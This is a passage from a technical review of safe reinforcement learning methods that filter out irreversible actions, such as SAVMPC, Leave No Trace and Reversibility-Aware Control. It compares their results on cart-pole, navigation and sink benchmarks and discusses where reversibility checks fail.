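The absence of missed unsafe actions is encouraging, but Pflueger and Everett don't report how many of the proposals were unsafe, and without that number the miss rate can't be bounded. The robot was also an easy case. Its model has no momentum, so as long as it is allowed to stand still, it can always avoid a collision by stopping. A program that only checked the next position for a collision would have done as well as the oracle.

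### Learning what can be undone

Without a simulator, an agent can try to learn from experience which actions are reversible. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies that take turns. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* then tries to return the agent to its starting position. A critic estimates how well the reset policy would do after each action. If the reset policy earns a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this estimate is roughly the probability of getting back. If the estimate for the forward policy's proposed action is too low, the reset policy takes over.

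The method was meant to save people from resetting the robot by hand. In a simulated puck-pushing task, it eventually earned as much reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and earned more reward. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this agent, too, has to encounter a danger, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid it. They also count every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

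*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility from the order of events. It trains a network to predict which of two moments from the same recording came first. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, the network learns to order them confidently, which suggests that something irreversible happened in between. The paper's method, *Reversibility-Aware Control* (RAC), rejects actions that seem too hard to reverse.

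The order of events is only indirect evidence of whether an action can be undone. If a robot always drives from the kitchen to the hall and never back, the kitchen always comes first, even though the robot could easily return. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method considers only a short, fixed stretch of time and applies the same threshold to every situation.

Pflueger and Everett compared both methods with SAVMPC while agents trained on two tasks. In the first, the agent had to keep a pole on a cart within 12° of vertical and earned extra reward for letting it lean. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a sinkhole. The results are averages over ten runs.

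| Agent | Cart-pole: final reward | Cart-pole: episodes with a violation | Navigation: final reward | Navigation: episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 542 | 77.3% | 959 | 4.6% |
| Reversibility-Aware Control | 539 | 35.1% | 968 | 4.0% |
| Leave No Trace | 120 | 58.5% | 376 | 6.1% |
| Filter with a true oracle | 538 | 0% | 782 | 0% |
| Filter with SAVMPC | 534 | 0% | 843 | 0% |

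On cart-pole, SAVMPC did about as well as the oracle in every respect. On the navigation task, its reward was 61 higher than the oracle's, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs of either agent. Leave No Trace's low reward may be due to its learning algorithm, which was different from the one the other agents used.

Both filters lowered the robot's reward on the navigation task. The theorem that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best achievable reward does not apply here, because the oracle in this experiment could only refuse actions, not correct them. After too many refusals the episode ended, probably before the robot had reached the goal and collected its reward of 1,000.

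Learned reversibility can fail badly. In the benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), agents had to navigate past a sink that pulls harder than they can push. With the sink at full size, agents trained with Leave No Trace were trapped in almost every test run. None were trapped when the pull was 80% of the agents' maximum force and everything else stayed the same.

Shaik and Venkataraman also built a *reset oracle*. It saves the simulator's state, searches for a way back to the start, and then restores the saved state. They call its count of irreversible states a lower bound, but it seems to be an upper bound, because a search that misses a way back counts a reversible state as irreversible. They used the oracle's labels to train a safety critic. The table shows how often agents were trapped at different sink sizes.

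| Sink size (1 = largest) | No filter | Learned critic | Filter with the reset oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 89% | 88% | 0% |
| 1 | 93% | 91% | 0% |

With the two largest sinks, the agents protected by the oracle never reached the goal either, although a route existed. In another task, a block started sliding towards the edge of a table, and the robot arm couldn't get in front of it. The critic predicted the falls accurately, but in the hardest version tested with the filters, the block fell about 95% of the time with any filter or none. Most of these runs apparently started in a state from which the arm could not prevent the fall.

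### Harmless actions that cannot be undone

Returning to an earlier state is often much harder than staying safe. The car in the earlier examples has no reverse gear, so it can never get back to a larger gap. If SAVMPC required an exact return, it would reject every action that moves the car forward, including braking.

A reverse gear helps only if the search looks far enough ahead. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s, and brakes for a second, which takes it to 12 m and 6 m/s. To get back to both 20 m and 10 m/s, it has to stop, reverse to 32.5 m and accelerate towards the wall again, which takes nine seconds if it can accelerate at 4 m/s² in both directions. Bastani's check would need to simulate only the 1.5 seconds the car takes to stop.

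Fuel and battery charge cause a similar problem. The drone needs three units of charge to land and uses one unit per step to hover. If the check requires it to return to exactly the same charge, hovering is never allowed, because the drone can't recharge in the air. If the check tolerates a difference of one unit, hovering is always allowed, because each step uses only one. The check then approves hovering with three units left, which leaves the drone with too little charge to land.

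The same thing can happen near an obstacle. As Pflueger and Everett write the condition, a plan with no actions counts if s′ is already within δ of s. With δ = 0.15, a robot 0.10 from an obstacle could therefore move 0.12 forward, hit the obstacle and still pass, unless the simulator separately marks the collision as final. They acknowledge that a looser tolerance makes the check more likely to miss unsafe actions, although they found no such misses in their experiments. Choosing a tolerance that is certain to be small enough would require knowing how close the agent is to failure, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

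### Harm that can be undone

The argument works only if failure is permanent. A car that breaks the speed limit can slow down again, so the check would allow it to speed. A robot that bumps into someone can back away, and if the simulator records only positions, the state doesn't include the bruise. Pflueger and Everett limit their method to failures that can't be undone, but their cart-pole task meets this condition only because the simulated episode ended when the pole reached 12°. A pole leaning at 13° can often be brought upright again.

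In these tests, people had to build much of the oracle's knowledge into the simulator, including the 12° limit and how close to the sinkhole is too close. The method saves more work where failure follows from the simulated physics, as when a robot flips over on rough ground and can't right itself. But if the simulator doesn't model gripper breakage, the search will find a way back from an action that would break a real gripper.

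SAVMPC also must be able to reset the environment when every proposal has been rejected. This is easy in a simulator, but a car in traffic can't be put back at the start. The car could instead try to follow its saved plans, most recent first, but each plan ends only near the state where the next one begins, so errors could add up.

If a simulator is accurate enough to check actions this way, an engineer could also train the agent inside it, where failures do no harm. The check would then be most useful after training, which is when Bastani intended people to use his.
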